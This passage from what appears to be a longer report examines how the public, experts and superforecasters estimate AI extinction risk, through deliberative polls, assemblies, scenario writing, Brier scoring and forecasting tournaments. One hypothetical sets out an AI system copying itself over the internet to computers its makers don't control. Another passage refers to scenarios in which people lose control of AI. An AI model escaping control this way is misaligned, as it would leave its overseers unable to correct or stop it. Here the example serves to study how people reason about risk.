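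Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. People who had only talked about travel showed no such pattern. This suggests facts and arguments can move average opinion in roughly the same direction as a full deliberative poll, even without discussion with other citizens.

The spread of opinion followed a different pattern. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation (a measure of how far apart people's answers are) fell by about 0.13 in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chats. Perhaps people's views converge only when they have to listen to each other, but the evidence for this is thin, because the rise after the chats wasn't clearly different from the rise among people who discussed travel. Views that converge also don't necessarily become more accurate, since people can persuade each other of something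 false.

### Deliberating about extinction

All these polls concern systems that exist or soon will. No deliberative poll with a random sample seems to have covered superintelligence or human extinction.

Project Save the World, a group that holds discussions of global threats, ran a five-week inquiry into AI starting in late October 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints the final session. Fifteen people paid to register for the inquiry, and eight took part in the final session, including an electrical engineer, an interpreter and two people who study wild animals. Between meetings, they had read articles and watched videos by AI specialists.

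The transcript shows how people reason about the danger, which surveys miss. Alexey Prokhorenko, the interpreter, said that even a 2% or 5% risk would be unacceptable. Leon Kosals, a professor, distinguished malicious people from AI agents that are themselves malicious, which is the difference between misuse and loss of control. When the moderator, Metta Spencer, asked about machines escaping human control, Rose Dyson said that people should be very worried, then turned to the water and energy that data centres use, which is a real but different problem.

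The session gives little evidence that discussion improved anyone's judgement. No one surveyed the participants before or after it, and Spencer judged agreement partly by counting nods. Her question about loss of control came with the names of three famous scientists who are alarmed and none who aren't. The participants had also chosen to spend five weeks on the risks of AI, so we would expect them to take those risks seriously.

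Some people want to put these questions to citizens' assemblies, whose members agree on recommendations as well as giving opinions. One in French-speaking Switzerland brought together 40 citizens in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals on AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help decide how fast the most powerful systems develop.

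*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, but not to diagnosing technical incidents. The same division makes sense for extinction. An assembly could decide, as Prokhorenko did, whether a 2% risk is worth running, but it couldn't find out whether the risk is 2%. Long arguments between experts and superforecasters haven't settled that either, as the next section explains.

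### When lay people write the scenario

Researchers can also ask people to write about the future instead of reacting to someone else's account of it. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, had 106 Americans write short stories about how personal chatbots might help or harm individuals and society. Participants then explained why those effects mattered to them and how the effects related to their values.

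Unlike the German ratings, a story shows what its writer pictured. The writer also has to connect a chatbot to a consequence, so a reader can see whether the writer has a cause in mind or only a bad ending. Because people explain their values separately, a researcher can distinguish disagreement about what chatbots will do from disagreement about whether it would be bad.

*Anticipating Impacts* (2023), which uses scenario-writing to study AI in the news, says the method aims to describe plausible futures rather than predict. It distinguishes scenarios about what will happen from those about what can happen, and considers the latter more suitable for assessing AI's effects. A p(doom) question asks what will happen, so even an excellent scenario wouldn't justify its writer's answer.

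The paper also describes good scenarios as having a plausible story and compelling characters, which help an audience take them seriously. These qualities are useful for starting a discussion, but Tversky and Kahneman's work gives us reason to distrust them when we estimate probabilities.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite stories set in the United States in 2029 about harms such as political manipulation and unemployment. One of the policies it considers would require publishers to provide tools for identifying articles written by AI. Comparing the versions of a story may help to assess a policy, but it doesn't show what the public understands.

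Giving the same task to lay people could show how well they understand the scenarios they describe. Suppose Colin writes a story in which an AI system copies itself over the internet to computers its makers don't control. A researcher then tells him that a new law has cut such systems off from the internet, and asks him to revise the story. If he understands his scenario, he will find the system another way out or have it fail to escape. If he leaves the escape unchanged and adds some police officers at the end, he can picture the disaster vividly but doesn't know how it comes about.

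## Whether forecasts about AI can be checked, and how the public compares

Colin could revise his story flawlessly and still not know how likely it is to come true. To judge whether people's probabilities are accurate, researchers have to compare them with what happens. This is routine for elections and oil prices but almost impossible for an AI catastrophe.

### How researchers score a forecast

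The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Colin's forecast of a 30% chance of driverless vans at his firm can score in two ways:

- The vans arrive: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49
- They don't arrive: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Colin believes an event has a 30% chance and says so, his expected score is 0.21 (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09). If he says 10% to sound sure of himself, it rises to 0.25.

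Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is only part of accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take a coat. That forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, while one who could tell wet days from dry ones would score close to zero.

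### What ten safe years would prove

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 50%, another puts it at 1%, and both think the risk is the same every year. There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100, so the probability of getting through the first ten safely is

- for the person who says 50%: 0.50^(10/74) ≈ 0.91
- for the person who says 1%: 0.99^(10/74) ≈ 0.999

Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.1 to 1. Someone who began the decade thinking the two estimates equally likely would end it 52% confident in the lower one. Even reaching 2100 safely would favour the lower estimate by only about 2 to 1 (0.99 against 0.50).

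The result depends on when people expect the danger. If the person who says 50% thinks all of the risk falls before 2036, ten safe years count against that view by 2 to 1. If they think nothing can go wrong before 2040, ten safe years are no evidence against their view.

A long track record on other subjects helps less than we might hope, because the Brier score barely penalises mistakes about rare events. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% overstates the danger tenfold, but this worsens their expected score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. An error of ten percentage points on an ordinary question, such as an election, worsens it by 0.01. It would take more than 120 of the tenfold exaggerations to do as much damage to a forecaster's total score, so two people could have equally good records even though one of them habitually exaggerates the risk of disaster.

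### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether argument can settle the matter if events can't. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 89 of the 169 participants were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run for American intelligence agencies.

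Participants spent four months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to change each other's minds. The institute could not pay them for being right about 2100, so it offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts. They point out that this would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence impartially, since each group should have treated the other's considered opinion as evidence. They think participants looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions where nobody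 could soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how much risk other participants would see.

There are also more mundane explanations. In replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained that they had to argue in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users. One said they often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning behind the original forecast was no longer fresh. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

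The gap between the medians also partly reflects who signed up. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament didn't check whether its participants would have given much lower figures in the "1 in X" format, as the college graduates did. A member of the institute's staff expected the format to have a smaller effect on people used to probabilities. That is likely, but the effect on the graduates was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter.

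### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By 2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
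| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One such surprise, with a probability of 2.3%, could be bad luck. Four in the same direction look more like a shared mistake about the speed of progress. But they are weaker evidence than four unrelated surprises would be, because a system that is better at mathematics tends to do well on several of these tests.

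The forecasters overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology. Superforecasters expected those machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions is poor evidence that someone could foresee a sudden break with the past, such as an AI catastrophe.

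The institute also had forecasts from educated members of the public. Their average accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of that group. Some of the gap must come from effort, because tournament participants had months to research their answers and could read each other's reasoning. Still, the comparison is the clearest evidence that lay people's forecasts on these subjects are less accurate than those of specialists and practised forecasters.

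None of this helped show who was right about extinction. The institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. But only 38 questions had been resolved, and only some of those were about AI, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed.

### The public in the LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, LEAP, which has asked for forecasts about AI every month since June 2025. Its first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers specify in advance how they will decide each outcome, and they reward accuracy. Arvind Narayanan, one of the project's authors, considers probabilities of extinction by AI too unreliable to guide policy. This is consistent with his work on LEAP,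 because most of its questions concern things that can be counted.

The public sample is not typical of the public, and ordinary poll respondents would probably do worse at forecasting. The institute first invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in its earlier projects on CloudResearch Connect, a platform for recruiting study participants. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the American population. Weighting can correct for age or party but not for practice at forecasting. Participants also spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, while the Germans who rated 15 statements about AI took under ten minutes.

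The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. The table adds results from two surveys from spring 2026, which the institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
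|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US rideshare trips in autonomous vehicles by end of 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by end of 2026, in human working time | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
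| Share of respondents expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The last two rows show that the superforecasters were the most likely to expect a serious accident or attack, yet also the most positive about AI overall. The public was the least positive, but thought such an event only half as likely as the superforecasters did. If lay people had answered from a general dislike of AI, they should have called a disaster likely. They seem instead to expect a weaker technology that makes life worse in ordinary ways. For example, two thirds thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% thought the same about taking difficult decisions.

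Their 35% is lower than the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a threat to human survival, but the samples differ, and people can be concerned about a disaster without thinking it likely.

Few of LEAP's forecasts can be checked yet, but early signs suggest that the public underestimated the pace of progress. The public's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was a score of 50% by 2030, while the experts' was 75%. The best score had already reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, the testing group METR reported a model that managed software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's forecast of three hours.

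The experts also underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. AI helped to prove one of the others, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. One success doesn't show that 60% was wrong, but it came 14 years before the deadline, and a quarter of the experts had given less than a 30% chance.

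Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why the public expects slower progress. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected faster progress. People may not have heard how quickly AI is improving. But respondents can also misunderstand the questions in any such survey. LEAP's organisers dropped a question about AI in schools because so many people had misread it, and *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to their report on another question.

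Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar ranking by scoring predictions against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had some interest in finding the sceptics wrong, but the tournament's results support the same conclusion.

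### Whether Colin could borrow a forecast

Lay people can draw on others' forecasts. ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, puts the same questions to AI systems, superforecasters and members of the public. Epoch AI says the questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so an AI system can't have memorised them.

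In October 2025, superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, while the best model tested scored 0.101 (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). The median member of the public had fallen from second to 22nd in the rankings, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. This was because many AI systems had overtaken them, not because people had become worse at forecasting.

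The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The company has a commercial interest in their reputation, but the institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time. However, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems in a live contest.

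So Colin could probably get a better forecast of next year's election from an AI system than he could make himself, but he would have less reason to trust its forecasts about AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

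### Why expert opinion is a poor standard for p(doom)

These results suggest that experts are a reasonable standard for judging lay forecasts of near-term progress, but experts disagree about catastrophe, so there is no single expert opinion to compare lay forecasts with.

LEAP's experts disagree about many things, and their specialisms don't explain why. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The experts were also unsure of their own answers. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

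Knowledge might explain more of the gap. In Field's survey, the specialists who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. If differences in knowledge fully explained the gap, bringing informed people together should narrow it.

The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI, work together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

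Such questions are hard to find because the two camps have similar expectations for the near future. In the earlier tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. One commenter on that tournament thought they disagreed less about when powerful AI would arrive than about how to reason. The worried participants reasoned from the details of how AI might go wrong, while the sceptics relied on how rarely predictions of doom come true. A new test result wouldn't settle a dispute about how to reason.

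Colin's 5% lies between the two groups' estimates, and neither group has a record that shows he should move towards it.

### How much a short-range record is worth

LEAP's organisers hope that checkable questions can indirectly ground long-range forecasts. If some people keep forecasting AI accurately over one year and then over five, it seems sensible to give more weight to what they expect over fifty. Early warning signs might also show which path we are on.

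Two people can respond correctly to the same warning sign and still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. If an event is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. A person who started at 20% should go up to 71%, and a person who started at 0.12% should go up to about 1.2%.

Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not extend to unprecedented events. An analysis of about a million resolved forecasts, described in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), found good calibration overall but systematic bias in some areas with very serious consequences. Whether humanity keeps control of AI depends on AI's abilities, politics and culture, and skill at predicting one of these may not carry over to the others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting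 alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's abilities well by extending trends on graphs have done much worse on politics and culture.

The AI Digest asked 421 forecasters, mostly fairly new to the field, to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Three quarters of the forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for two hard tests were almost exactly right, at 1.1 against an actual 1.13 on machine-learning research problems and 40% against 40.7% on FrontierMath. They were less accurate about how other people would react to AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be taking in revenue at a rate of $16 billion a year, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology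 as the country's most important problem, roughly three times the actual share. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Detailed AI scenarios have an advantage over those in the psychology experiments, because people can check dated, measurable details. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. Kokotajlo helped to write the scenario, so this is partly self-assessment, but anyone can compare the scenario's numbers with events. The grades give readers a reason to take its account of AI's growing abilities seriously, but they don't cover the later chapters, in which people lose control.

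The forecasting record on AI progress is somewhat relevant to the risk of catastrophe, because the experts think catastrophe is more likely if progress is rapid. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Suppose Colin uses those figures, considers only slow and rapid progress, and thinks them equally likely. His estimate is 6%. If he learns how often forecasters have underestimated AI and decides that rapid progress is four times as likely as slow, his estimate rises to 8.4%.

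That is a sensible response to evidence, but the 2% and the 10% are untested. A person who thinks rapid progress carries a 0.1% risk could accept all the evidence that AI is progressing rapidly and still put the risk no higher than 0.1%.
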